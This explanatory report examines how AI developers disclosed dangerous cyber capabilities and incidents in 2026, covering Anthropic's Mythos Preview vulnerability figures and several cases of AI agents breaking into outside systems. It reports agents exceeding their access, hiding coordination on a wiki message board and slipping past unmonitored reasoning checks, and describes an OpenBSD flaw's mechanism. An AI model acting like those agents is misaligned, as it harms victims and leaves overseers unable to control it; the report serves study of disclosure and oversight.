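All the measurements of attacks concern particular flaws, nearly all of which had a known fix. They give developers good reasons to tell the software maker first, to treat even a 24-word description as useful to an attacker, and to help users install patches quickly. They can't show what happens when a developer announces a general capability without giving details of any flaw.

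None of the AI tests can show whether such an announcement persuades more people to attack, because in each test a researcher tells the agent to attack. The tests also leave out defenders who respond to the same news by spending more on security.

The methods used to study real attacks are hard to apply to disclosures about AI models. Arora and colleagues could estimate the effect of publishing a flaw by comparing it with others that stayed secret at the same time. An announcement about a model reaches every attacker and defender on the same day, so there is no comparison group. If attacks rise in the following months, the cause might be the announcement, the release of a rival model, or an ordinary increase in crime.

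Researchers could partly measure an announcement's effects by asking security teams what they changed afterward and when, or by watching whether criminals on underground forums start asking for the model by name. This would at least show who acted on the news first.

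## Case report on Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

Claude Mythos Preview is an unusually good case for studying who acts on news of a dangerous capability. Anthropic has published running totals of how many software flaws its models found, how many it reported, and how many the software's makers fixed. Patrick Garrity, a researcher at the security company VulnCheck, has been checking those totals since April.

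### What Anthropic published on 7 April

Anthropic published a 244-page system card and a technical post alongside its announcement. According to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, the system card was Anthropic's first for a model it hadn't put on sale.

The technical post *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how the researchers searched for flaws. They put a program on a machine cut off from the internet and asked the model, in about a paragraph, to find a security vulnerability in it. Many copies of the model worked in parallel, each on a different file, starting with the files the model rated most likely to contain flaws. Another copy then checked whether each reported flaw was real and worth attention.

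In about a thousand runs on OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security, Mythos Preview produced several dozen findings, including a 27-year-old flaw that let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. The runs cost less than $20,000 in total. Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked the model to work overnight on a way to run their own code on someone else's machine, and they had a working exploit by morning.

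Carlini and colleagues explained the OpenBSD flaw in enough detail for any competent engineer to check it against the public code. When two computers exchange data, the receiver can confirm which ranges of bytes have arrived, and OpenBSD keeps a list of the gaps. OpenBSD checked that the end of each range was valid but didn't check the start. The byte numbers wrap around after about four billion, so an attacker could pick a start so far away that it counted as both below the gap and above the highest byte confirmed so far, which should be impossible. OpenBSD then deleted the only gap on its list, tried to attach a new one to it, and crashed.

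Software makers had fully patched fewer than 1 per cent of the potential flaws that Anthropic had found, so Carlini and colleagues described very few in detail, described some in general terms, and left out the rest. They admitted that this made some of their claims hard to verify.

Anthropic gave about 50 organisations access to Mythos Preview. It offered them and later participants up to $100 million of free use, donated $4 million to groups that support open-source security, and promised a public report within 90 days.

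### How a hash proves what a company knew

Carlini and colleagues published cryptographic hashes of their reports so that readers could check some of the hidden claims later. A hash function is a public formula that turns a document of any length into a short string of characters. The same document always produces the same string, but changing even one comma produces a completely different one. One unpatched flaw was in a virtual machine monitor, the software that keeps one cloud customer's programs apart from another's. The hash for that flaw was 56 characters long and began with b63304b2.

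Once the maker has patched the flaw, Anthropic can publish the report. Anyone can then run the report through the same hash function, SHA-3, and compare the result with the hash Anthropic posted earlier. If the two match, Anthropic must have had that exact report when it posted the hash.

The method works because nobody knows a practical way to run the formula backwards. Each of the 56 characters has 16 possible values, which makes 2^224 possible strings, so an attacker who tried documents at random would have almost no chance of finding a match. A short, predictable document would be less safe, because someone could guess its text, such as "there is a flaw in Firefox", and check whether the hash matched. The documents that Anthropic now hashes are much harder to guess because, according to its *About this dashboard* (2026), they include the flaw's location in the code and the steps for reproducing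 it.

A company that wanted to cheat would have an easier job than an attacker, because it could write both documents itself. It would need two different reports with the same hash, so that it could decide later which one to reveal. Finding such a pair takes about 2^112 attempts. A billion computers, each making a billion attempts a second, would need roughly 160 million years.

Even so, a hash proves fairly little until the company reveals the document. Carlini and colleagues pointed out that the hidden files could be empty. A real report might describe a trivial flaw, or one that a person had found without the model's help. A company could also post thousands of hashes and reveal only the reports that made it look good.

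In May, Anthropic opened a public ledger of hashes whose rules partly address this last problem. Anthropic never removes a hash, and it marks withdrawn ones. But if it withdraws a report before revealing it, outsiders see only the hash and a date. The date is weak evidence because it comes from Anthropic's own records and can be earlier than the day the company calculated the hash. Proving when a hash first appeared on the page requires an independent copy from that time.

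### The figures of 22 May

Anthropic published its first full set of figures on 22 May. It had used Mythos Preview to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects. The model had flagged 23,019 suspected flaws and rated 6,202 of them high or critical in severity. Six outside security firms, and in a few cases Anthropic itself, had checked 1,752 of these. They found that 1,587 (90.6 per cent) were real and confirmed 1,094 (62.4 per cent) as high or critical.

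One of the real vulnerabilities was in wolfSSL, encryption software that billions of devices use. It would have let an attacker forge the certificates that prove a website is genuine, so a fake bank site could have looked exactly like the real one.

Anthropic expected nearly 3,900 of the 6,202 to be high or critical, assuming that the unchecked flaws would be confirmed at the same rate as the checked ones. That estimate may be too high. Carlini and colleagues had written in April that they sent the most severe flaws to human reviewers first, in which case the remaining ones are probably less serious on average.

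Anthropic estimated that it had reported 530 high or critical flaws to the maintainers of open-source programs, who had patched 75 of them. Anthropic had yet to report another 827 confirmed flaws. Coopersmith (2026), in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, passed on Anthropic's totals for flaws of every severity to a security mailing list. Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws in 281 projects, and maintainers had patched 97.

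Anthropic's partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity in their own software. This number is harder to assess, because Anthropic didn't say how many of the flaws had been confirmed or fixed. It did give some individual results, such as Cloudflare's 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high or critical. Cloudflare thought the model raised fewer false alarms than human testers do.

### Why repair lagged behind discovery

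Mythos Preview had made finding flaws much quicker, but people still did most of the work of repairing them. Somebody has to reproduce each suspected flaw, judge how serious it is, check whether a fix already exists and write a report. A maintainer then has to understand the report, design a patch that doesn't break anything else and release it. Anthropic reported that flaws of high or critical severity took two weeks to patch on average.

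Many maintainers are volunteers, and they were already receiving large numbers of poor AI-written bug reports from other people. Several told Anthropic they were badly overstretched, and some asked it to report flaws more slowly so they would have time to design patches. Others asked for the model's findings straight away. Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws, including 1,129 that it sent without further checking at the maintainers' request.

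The number of patches was low partly because many maintainers still had weeks left of the 90 days Anthropic normally gives them before it publishes a flaw. Some maintainers also release patches without announcing them, so Anthropic may have missed a few.

Companies that scanned their own code fixed flaws much faster. Anthropic had begun selling a tool called Claude Security, and in three weeks customers used it with Claude Opus 4.7, a generally available model, to patch more than 2,100 flaws. Anthropic didn't say how serious the flaws were. Its explanation for the speed is plausible, since a company can tell an employee to fix a flaw in its own program, whereas a volunteer has to find the time.

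A maintainer who can repair ten flaws a month gains little from hearing about a hundred. But if Anthropic reports flaws more slowly, other people have more time to find them first, and some already had. Garrity's *Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger* described an OpenSSL flaw that the security company AISLE had found and fixed well before Anthropic reported it. By September, *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) had counted 18 flaws in the ledger that maintainers had patched before Anthropic told them. The people who found these flaws wanted them repaired, but nobody knows how many criminals found the same ones.

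Garrity estimated in June that, at the pace of the first two months, Anthropic would need about 2.4 years to work through the suspected flaws its model had found. Some of these would turn out not to be real, but the model was still finding more.

### The promised report and the latest figures

Anthropic's 90-day deadline for a public report passed on 6 July. VulnCheck had said in April that this report would be "the real tell", but Garrity did not mention it in his reviews of 28 July and 8 September. Anthropic may have regarded its May update as the report, since the update appeared halfway through the 90 days. In that update, however, Anthropic said it would provide much more detail once users had widely installed the patches.

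Anthropic also added no entries to the ledger until about the end of August. *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) found that in late July it still contained only its original 1,611 entries, although more than 150 flaws had passed their publication deadline.

Whether this delay did harm depends on the flaw. If no patch existed, withholding details past 90 days may well have protected users. But a deadline makes maintainers hurry only if they believe it will be kept, and Anthropic's policy was confusing. Garrity noted that Anthropic promised in one place to publish details after 90 days or when a patch came out, whichever was sooner, but said in another that it would generally wait 45 days after a patch.

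By 2 November Anthropic (2026) had much larger totals to report.

| | 22 May | 2 November |
|---|---|---|
| Suspected flaws | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Projects that received reports | 281 | 680 |
| Reported flaws with a patch | 97 | 629 |
| Share of reported flaws with a patch | 6 per cent | 12 per cent |

The number of reported flaws without a patch had tripled, from about 1,500 to about 4,460, even though the share with a patch had doubled. The November totals include discoveries by other Claude models as well as Mythos Preview, and they don't measure how many users have installed the 629 patches.

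Garrity got a much lower count from the ledger, which marked only 217 flaws as fixed, according to VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). Anthropic withholds most details of a flaw from the ledger until its disclosure window closes, which might explain part of the difference.

Outside firms had by then reviewed 6,376 findings and confirmed 94.2 per cent as real. Anthropic counts a finding as real even if someone had already reported it, or if a maintainer is unlikely to fix it, for instance because attackers can't normally reach the faulty code. So the model seldom reported flaws that didn't exist, but an unknown share of its findings were no use to maintainers.

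Maintainers also rated the flaws as less serious than the model did. In September, Garrity found that Claude had rated 91.5 per cent of the flaws assessed by both as high or critical, while maintainers had rated 51.3 per cent that way. But in April, the contractors who reviewed 198 reports for Anthropic had agreed exactly with the model's rating 89 per cent of the time. Maintainers usually know better how people run their software, but they may also prefer to think that a flaw in their own work is minor.

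In October Anthropic launched a scanner that maintainers can run themselves, which leaves them to check the results. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) describes how Anthropic sent 45 reports to Daniel Stenberg, who maintains curl, a program for transferring data. By early November he had analysed 34 of them. He had confirmed six as real but of low severity, and 19 weren't vulnerabilities. Curl is only one project, but these results suggest that many unchecked reports take more of maintainers' time than they are worth.

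In early October, Anthropic said it had sent nearly 5,000 unverified reports to maintainers who wanted everything in bulk. The November dashboard listed only 3,225 direct reports, because Anthropic had stopped counting the many reported flaws it found to be duplicates of its other findings.

### Whether outsiders could check the claims

In April outsiders had very little information. VulnCheck searched the CVE records, the standard public catalogue of software flaws, and found 40 entries that credited Anthropic's researchers or their collaborators. Anthropic had publicly tied only one of these to Project Glasswing. It was a flaw in the FreeBSD operating system that let a stranger take over a machine.

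That count depended more on how Anthropic labelled its discoveries than on how many it had made. VulnCheck's list also included the wolfSSL flaw but credited only Nicholas Carlini of Anthropic, while Anthropic's May update described it as Mythos Preview's discovery. VulnCheck also believed that the OpenBSD, FFmpeg and Linux flaws were still unpatched, although Anthropic had announced on 7 April that the software's makers had patched them. A simple public list would have prevented both misunderstandings.

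AISLE tested the claims by trying to reproduce Anthropic's published examples with smaller, cheaper, publicly available models. It succeeded, which suggests that other models could also recognise these flaws. But AISLE already knew from Anthropic's account that the flaws existed and roughly where they were, while Anthropic had to find them among thousands of files, most of which contained nothing of interest. A model that recognises a flaw when shown the right code may be of little use for such a search, especially if it also flags harmless code.

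Recognising a flaw is also much easier than exploiting it, and Anthropic reported its largest improvement in exploits. When Carlini and colleagues asked Opus 4.6 to exploit flaws in part of Firefox, it succeeded twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview produced 181 working exploits. The test left out some of the browser's usual defences. AISLE's replication still weakens the hope that withholding the model will keep these flaws hidden, since attackers can use small public models too.

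In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier (2026) complained in June that Anthropic was refusing to release details and asking people to trust it. He found something "fishy" in the figures because almost none of the flaws had patches. His complaint about trust was fair, since Anthropic had claimed thousands of serious flaws and its ledger at the time showed only 27 repaired. The low number of patches is less suspicious because the maintainers were so overworked. Schneier also denied that Mythos Preview was better than other models at finding flaws, but without the missing details he couldn't show that either.

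The best outside support came from organisations with private access. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, has two simulated networks in which an attack requires many steps. It reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both attacks. This is good evidence that the model was dangerous, though it doesn't confirm the number of flaws Anthropic had found.

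Mozilla's result is more relevant to that number, because Mozilla makes Firefox and could judge the reports itself. It found and fixed 271 flaws in Firefox 150 while testing Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with Opus 4.6. Some of the increase may have come from searching harder or from practice with the earlier model. But the flaws were probably real, since Mozilla had little reason to spend its engineers' time on false reports.

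### Widening access in stages

Anthropic has gradually let more defenders use the model and its successors. *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2 June 2026) announced that the project was adding about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. Each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements first. Anthropic warned that other AI companies would soon have comparable models and might release them without safeguards.

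On 21 August, Anthropic opened part of the next model, Claude Mythos 5, to a much larger group. *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) explained that business customers could use it to scan code they owned. They would get a list of flaws and suggested patches but couldn't instruct the model directly, so they couldn't ask it for an exploit. This removes much of the risk while keeping the most useful result. The list of flaws would still be valuable to anyone who stole it.

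Anthropic also offered $35 million in credits to groups that help maintainers secure open-source software. This was a sensible response to the backlog, although the shortage in May was of people's time, which credits for using a model don't pay for. In October, Anthropic began taking applications from security professionals for more direct access to its most capable models.

### Who acted on the announcement and who on private access

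Most of the traceable repairs came through private channels. Mozilla and Cloudflare used the model themselves, and the maintainers behind the 629 patches in November received reports from Anthropic or the firms it hired. Almost all of this could have happened without a public announcement. Publicity may have helped a little, because a volunteer who had read about Mythos Preview was probably more likely to open a message about it.

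It is harder to find people who made software safer because of the public announcement alone. Anthropic said in May that the project had spurred many other organisations to scan their own code with models already on sale, but it didn't name them. Some customers of Claude Security may have bought it because of the news, though others may just have wanted a tool that finds bugs.

The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, responded to the published figures by advising organisations that depended on any of the 281 affected projects to treat the flaws as emergencies. This was hard to do, because Anthropic names a project in its ledger only when the disclosure window closes. An organisation could have checked a list of all the software it used without learning which parts were at risk.

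Broader figures don't separate the effects of publicity from those of private access. Recorded Future's *H1 2026 Malware and Vulnerability Trends* notes that vulnerability reporting rose after the launch. Epoch AI, a research organisation, tracked a rise in severe flaws reported by 21 large software makers and projects. At least seven of the 21 are original Glasswing partners or belong to one, so private access could explain much of the increase.

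Publicity did more to help outsiders check Anthropic's findings. In April VulnCheck asked Anthropic to put its security advisories on a separate page, and in May Anthropic opened its dashboard. In June Garrity complained that the ledger omitted the FreeBSD flaw, and Anthropic's November list includes it. In September, when the ledger listed only two findings as duplicates, Garrity questioned Anthropic's claims about how many were valid. By November Anthropic had marked 1,654 as duplicates. The company may have made these changes for its own reasons, and they improved its records rather than anyone's software. But accurate records help defenders decide how seriously to take the next warning.

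There is less evidence that public pressure made the model safer. Anthropic had decided to withhold it before the announcement, so the public's reaction can't have caused that decision. It is also hard to identify a rival developer that changed its safeguards because of the April documents, though a company could easily do so without telling anyone.

### Whether attackers gained from the publication

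Garrity also looked for attacks that used these flaws. By late July, 126 of Anthropic's findings had led to published CVE entries, and attackers had exploited one of those flaws. That flaw, in the website publishing program Ghost, let a stranger read a site's database without logging in. By November, VulnCheck had found two exploited flaws among 442 CVE entries it attributed to Anthropic.

The Ghost attacks, some of which VulnCheck saw on its own decoy computers, are the closest thing to evidence that publication helped attackers. But attackers could have learned what they needed from Ghost's security advisory, which described the flaw they exploited, without Anthropic's announcement that its model could find flaws in general. Ghost's users also needed the advisory to know that they should update.

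Garrity combined Anthropic's findings with another list of flaws that researchers had found with AI, for a total of 1,061. Attackers had exploited 14 of them, or 1.3 per cent, close to the rate for all flaws in the first half of 2026. Attackers aren't yet favouring flaws that AI found, though some of these flaws were only a few weeks old and attacks often come much later.

Attacks in general didn't surge either. About 200 flaws were attacked within 31 days of publication in the first half of 2026, much the same as in 2024 and 2025. However, the median time between a flaw's publication and evidence of an attack fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80. This could mean attackers were using AI to work faster, but more than half of the six months came before the April announcement, so the figure can't show that the announcement contributed to the drop.

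Attackers were using AI by then, but Recorded Future found that in the first half of the year they mostly used it to improve familiar methods rather than leaving whole attacks to a model.

Any harm from the announcement itself would probably take longer to appear. Carlini and colleagues publicly reported that Mythos Preview's ability to exploit software had emerged from general improvements in coding and reasoning, not from specific training. They also published their method, which was simple, and roughly what it cost. A hostile government that read this in April and decided to build or steal a similar model might well have still lacked one in November.

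## Case reports on incidents disclosed promptly, late or by others

In 2026, AI agents from several frontier developers gained unauthorised access to other organisations' computer systems without any human telling them to. These incidents are easier to study than Anthropic's April announcement because each has a specific victim with a specific vulnerability to fix, and some of the dates are public.

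| Case | Event | Developer knew | Victim told | Public told | Who revealed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and a German wiki | Spring | Unknown | Unknown | By 5 September | Reuters |
| Anthropic and three organisations | From April | Late July | Unknown | 30 July | Anthropic |
| Google | May | Unknown | Unknown | September | A press report, then Google |
| OpenAI and the Medicare portal | 19 June | By 12 August | 10 September | 24 September | Australia's prime minister |
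| OpenAI and Hugging Face | From 11 July | 20 July | Noticed by itself | 16 July; OpenAI's role on 21 July | Hugging Face, then OpenAI |
| Meta | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | By 23 September | Meta |

The Medicare dates are in Australian time, which puts some of them a day later than in American accounts.

### Incidents missing from the table

The table covers a small part of the incidents. In October OpenAI said it had told more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents involving its agents, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. Many of these incidents may have been trivial, and an organisation that is warned privately can fix its systems without the public hearing about it. But counting only the public cases would badly underestimate the total.

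OpenAI has the most rows, but that doesn't prove that its agents behave worst, because a company that searches less will find less. OpenAI said it was spending more than $500,000 a day to search about 50 petabytes of its own records for misbehaviour.

Some incidents became public only because journalists found them. OpenAI's agents had used a German wiki, a website that anyone can edit, as a message board. OpenAI acknowledged this on 5 September, after a Reuters investigation, and said such incidents needed more transparency, according to Reuters' *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency* (2026). The company also promised to publish a framework for reporting them. The European Commission then confirmed that OpenAI had sent it a report about the wiki but wouldn't say when (Fortune, 2026), so it is unclear how long the regulator had known.

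According to Reuters' *Australia PM Albanese says OpenAI agent breached government website in June*, OpenAI's disclosures were late sometimes because the company had only just discovered the activity and sometimes because it had chosen not to disclose it. The known cases can't show how common such incidents are or how often companies hide them, because they exclude incidents that companies never noticed or successfully kept quiet.

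### The Medicare portal

Early on 19 June, an internal OpenAI agent researching medical spending tried and failed to get unpublished data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then broke into a statistics website run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved public and non-public data. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what happened next from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that a minister tabled in parliament.

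The agent seems to have done little damage. Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records, and that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the effect on privacy "minor". The flaw was more worrying, because the agent could send instructions through the public page without an account or a password and the server would carry them out. The agent read internal files and created a small test file. A criminal who found the same flaw could presumably have done more.

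OpenAI's security team had recorded the break-in by 12 August, during a review of billions of test and training runs. The company emailed Services Australia on 10 September, 83 days after the break-in and at least 29 days after noticing it.

The email went to an inbox for tip-offs from the public, which staff checked once a day. They opened it almost 36 hours after it arrived. By 15 September they had confirmed the flaw and had already started fixing the system. The news took nine days to reach the prime minister's office and the official who coordinates national cyber security.

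Albanese told the public two weeks after the email. Some of that wait was reasonable, since announcing a security hole before it is fixed invites people to exploit it. But the tabled messages show government staff worrying that OpenAI might announce the breach before they were ready to.

### What earlier notice would have let the government do

Services Australia took five days, including a weekend, to confirm the flaw after the email. If OpenAI had written on 12 August and the agency had worked at the same speed, it would have confirmed the flaw around 17 August, four weeks sooner. It could then have closed the hole, looked for other intruders while the records were fresher, and asked other agencies to check their own websites. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reported that the minister responsible later asked for the portal's data to be moved to a newer and better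 protected site. She could have asked for that in August too.

Ministers could also have complained in person. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, met Australia's deputy prime minister on 1 September, at least 20 days after his company learned of the break-in. The break-in didn't come up, according to Antena 3's *Culmea ironiei*, a Romanian account of reporting by Guardian Australia.

None of this would have undone the break-in, and there is no public evidence that anyone else used the flaw before Services Australia dealt with it. Earlier notice would have shortened a dangerous period, but it may not have prevented any harm. The government's review might settle some of this, but as Bot Mutiny points out, the government published the review's 18 recommendations and kept its findings private.

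The dates also show the limits of a notification deadline, since even an instant warning on 12 August would have come 54 days after the break-in. OpenAI could have given notice in June only if it had been monitoring its agents closely enough to see what they were doing.

The email was late, but it led a defender to repair a hole it didn't know it had. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, agreed at a parliamentary hearing that the breach "might not have been discovered" without the email. The case provides evidence, with dates, in favor of disclosure, though the developer made this disclosure in a private email.

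### OpenAI's evidence on 6 October

Kwon flew to Sydney for the hearing and opened with an apology. He said OpenAI had waited to contact anyone because it wanted to understand more of the facts first. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports that staff had also treated the break-in as a technical matter and looked for technical people to tell. Kwon called this a mistake. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) quotes his conclusion that "it is better to inform, even with partial information".

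The government gained very little from OpenAI's four extra weeks of fact-finding. OpenAI didn't need to finish its investigation to describe this flaw, Services Australia could test the description itself, and the email offered a briefing and supporting evidence for later. Waiting does have some merit, because hasty warnings are sometimes wrong and a company that sends them to 100 organisations will waste some people's time, as Anthropic's unverified bug reports did with software maintainers.

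Kwon also told the committee that he didn't think staff had used AI to write the email, though he offered to check. Guardian Australia then reported that OpenAI's legal and security teams had used AI for some of the wording and formatting, and that people had reviewed the result.

OpenAI said it now monitors models during tests, and an alarm goes off if one uses the internet in a way it shouldn't. Kwon said this had allowed the company to tell the New South Wales government about another hack within 48 hours, in the week before the hearing.

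The drop from 83 days to two is the clearest before-and-after comparison in any of these cases, even if it relies on Kwon's word and a single later incident. Public anger in Australia doesn't explain all of the drop, because OpenAI had announced wider monitoring on 26 August, four weeks before Australians heard about the breach. But Kwon linked the company's new practice of giving notice before it has all the facts to what it had learned in Australia. The case is decent evidence that pressure can change how a developer handles incidents.

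After the OpenAI agent breach, Australia announced plans on 10 November for an AI safety regulator and for rules that would make companies report hacks by their agents (Stanciuc, 2026, *Australia plans AI safety regulator after OpenAI agent breach*). Private notice alone probably wouldn't have prompted this response so quickly.

### Hugging Face and the meaning of "prompt"

Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, caught OpenAI's agents itself and contained the attack. It disclosed the attack on 16 July, five days before the public learned that the agents were OpenAI's. OpenAI therefore contributed almost nothing to stopping the attack.

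An internal security alert on 19 July led OpenAI to the agents, and the next day it learned that it was responsible for the attack. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) notes that OpenAI found this out after asking Hugging Face to cancel some login credentials and hearing that Hugging Face had already cancelled them.

Whether OpenAI disclosed the incident promptly depends on which date you count from. It told the public on 21 July, one day after making the connection, but the agents had been inside Hugging Face's systems ten days earlier. In late May, about eight weeks before the announcement, a team at OpenAI had seen an agent using an unauthorised message board and reaching the internet when it shouldn't have. If a deadline runs from when particular people learn of an incident, a company with poor internal communication can meet it because those people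 may be the last to find out.

OpenAI presented its July announcement as preliminary. A week later, OpenAI (2026) corrected it, adding that the agents had also got into four accounts on four other services. They had used one to relay traffic and another to store data, and had only read what was in the other two. The incomplete first account does not seem to have hurt anyone. In the same update, OpenAI promised to keep notifying the owners of affected services directly. It had recorded the Medicare break-in by 12 August, two weeks after that update, but did not tell Services Australia until September.

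### What the reports of 26 August added

Hugging Face published a technical post-mortem in July, and OpenAI presented a timeline at a security conference on 5 August. On 26 August, OpenAI published a 37-page technical report, and METR and Redwood Research published a 91-page analysis of how the agents had behaved. Much of what happened was already public by then, and these two reports mainly explained why nobody at OpenAI had stopped the agents sooner.

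OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) described the missed warnings. After the agents' activity caused an outage on 4 July, the security team removed exposed credentials and rebuilt the affected system, which happened to erase the message board. The managers in charge didn't know the board existed or what it meant. Testing resumed, and by 8 July the agents had a new board.

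OpenAI also admitted that its usual monitors, which check a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble, weren't running on these tests. It calculated that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. This is plausible, but during its investigation OpenAI had improved a monitor's ability to spot this sort of behaviour, so monitors may do worse on an incident nobody has studied yet.

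Other developers could use some of the details immediately. The agents were working on the ExploitGym benchmark, which has 898 tasks. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of them, and 93 per cent of the tasks the agents discussed on the message board were among those 198. So agents stuck on apparently impossible tasks did most of the scheming. A developer that runs the same test can remove such tasks, or reward an agent for reporting that it can't finish. OpenAI also found that its models were over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure when it ran them with the instructions and software that ChatGPT's customers get.

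OpenAI's response plan was also specific enough for outsiders to at least ask whether the company follows it. The company now expects staff to pause the activity if an alert is severe and they can't establish within 30 minutes that it is false.

METR and Redwood independently examined the agents' behaviour and how many were involved. They counted about 1,200 agents exchanging messages, about 700 of which joined the attack. But OpenAI had asked them to examine only 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune (2026). The warning signs from May and June, probably the most embarrassing part of the incident for the company, fell outside those dates. OpenAI deserves credit for publishing them anyway, but readers still have to rely mostly on OpenAI to explain why its staff missed them.

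Readers of the outside report can dispute METR's conclusions but can't rerun its analysis. Cotra, who works at METR, says the team published an appendix on its methods but not its code or the prompts it used. She thinks a careful reader can interpret the evidence about as well as she can.

Software users got most of their protection from a private report. The agents had exploited flaws in Artifactory, a program that many companies could be running. OpenAI reported the flaws to Artifactory's maker, which could patch them without a public report.

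### What other developers found and changed

After OpenAI's first announcement, Anthropic searched its own test runs and found break-ins at three organisations. It published its results on 30 July, almost four weeks before the long reports. OpenAI's short, incomplete notice was enough to start the search, which is a strong argument for disclosing quickly. Waiting for a polished account would have left the three incidents undiscovered for longer.

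Anthropic later also looked for cases like the Australian one, and its head of safeguards told the October hearing that the company had reviewed hundreds of millions of transcripts and found no break-ins at Australian government websites. That finding is useful to Australia, but outsiders can't check how good the search was.

On 5 August OpenAI disclosed incidents in evaluations that other organisations had run on its models, including one by the security company Irregular. *Third-party cyber evaluations involving OpenAI models* (Willison, 2026) quotes the explanation that Irregular had accidentally connected its test to the internet and the invented name of the target was also a real domain, so the model attacked a real website. Others who run such tests can learn from this disclosure and check the names of their own targets in an afternoon.

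It is less clear that OpenAI's reports led another company to build safer models. Anthropic slowed some of its training, but its own incidents could explain that. Google and Meta also disclosed incidents, but it is unknown whether OpenAI's example influenced them. The table would look the same if each company had disclosed only because it expected a reporter to call soon.

### When a misuse report says too little

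Developers also publish reports about customers who deliberately misuse their models. In these cases, the developer has a record of what the attacker asked the model to do, while the victim may not know that an attack took place.

In November 2025 Anthropic reported that spies had used its models in a hacking campaign. Some security specialists complained that the report had too little technical detail for defenders to act on. Security teams use indicators of compromise, such as the attackers' internet addresses and hashes of their files, to search their own records, and may find out the same day whether they were victims.

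A report like that can help attackers without helping defenders, which is a bad result on both sides of Swire's table. In Bostrom's terms, it spreads the idea, because other spies learn that the method is worth trying, but it leaves out the data defenders would use. OpenAI's email to Services Australia was late and went to the wrong place, but it described the model's actions in enough detail for the agency to confirm the flaw within days.

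A developer may have good reasons for leaving details out. It sees the conversation with its own model but may know little about the rest of the attack. Attackers change addresses quickly, so published ones may soon be out of date. A full explanation of how the company caught them would help the next group avoid detection, as would revealing the location of Swire's hidden camera. These reasons justify keeping some details from the public but not from likely targets, and a developer can't privately warn victims it hasn't identified.

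Anthropic's threat report of September 2026 covered a wider range of misuse. According to Allison-Hope and Wallace, the cases included a surveillance system that monitored about 25 million SIM cards in Mali, software for electronic warfare and for suppressing air defences in China, and guidance software for weapons in Yemen. Anthropic publishes these reports to help governments, security teams and other AI developers disrupt similar threats, and to give policymakers real cases to work from.

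Those readers need different things from the same case. Another developer could look for customers with similar projects if it knew what the requests looked like. A human rights group needs to know who ran the system in Mali and whom it watched, and a hash would not help it. A resident of Mali can do little with any of this information, except perhaps decide to leave their phone at home. Details of the weapons software that would help an engineer at another AI company recognise the work might also help someone copy it.

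Allison-Hope and Wallace argue that no single report can serve every audience, and that companies should decide who will use a report before writing it. They also want reports on a regular schedule, with the same categories each time. Otherwise a reader who sees more cases this year can't tell whether misuse has grown or the company has looked harder for it. OpenAI's rows in the table are hard to interpret for the same reason.

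A developer could address much of the complaint about the November report by publishing two versions, a short account for everyone and the technical indicators for security teams. The technical version would need to go somewhere more closely monitored than an inbox that someone opens once a day.

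## What developers publish and what the law requires

Since 2023, researchers have scored large AI developers on how much they disclose. The latest edition of Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) checks 13 companies against 100 indicators and includes DeepSeek, Alibaba, xAI and Midjourney for the first time.

All eight developers that appeared in both the 2023 and 2024 editions raised their scores, by an average of 19 points. AI21 Labs gained 50 points and OpenAI gained one. The average for all companies then fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025 (Stanford University, 2025).

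That fall doesn't prove that companies became more secretive, because in 2025 the researchers rewrote the indicators, made several of them harder to meet, and scored a different set of companies. They concluded that a company's openness depends mostly on how much it chooses to prioritize openness, not on industry-wide incentives. This conclusion is in tension with Bommasani and colleagues' hope that firms will compete to look careful, even though Rishi Bommasani also works on the index.

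A company gets a point on the index for publishing something. Many points have little to do with dangerous capabilities, because the index also covers how companies build their models and what happens after release.

### Promises in the safety frameworks

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) rates the safety frameworks of 12 companies on 65 criteria. The researchers work at SaferAI, an organisation that studies how AI companies manage risk. They adapted the criteria from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, which have decades of practice at preventing disasters.

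Anthropic scored highest, at 34 per cent, and Cohere scored lowest, at 8 per cent. The median was 18 per cent. A company that followed the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54 per cent, three times the median.

| Part of the framework | Median score | Score for copying the best practice on every criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Finding risks | 16 per cent | 47 per cent |
| Analysing risks | 17 per cent | 39 per cent |
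| Reducing risks | 21 per cent | 54 per cent |
| Governance | 20 per cent | 75 per cent |

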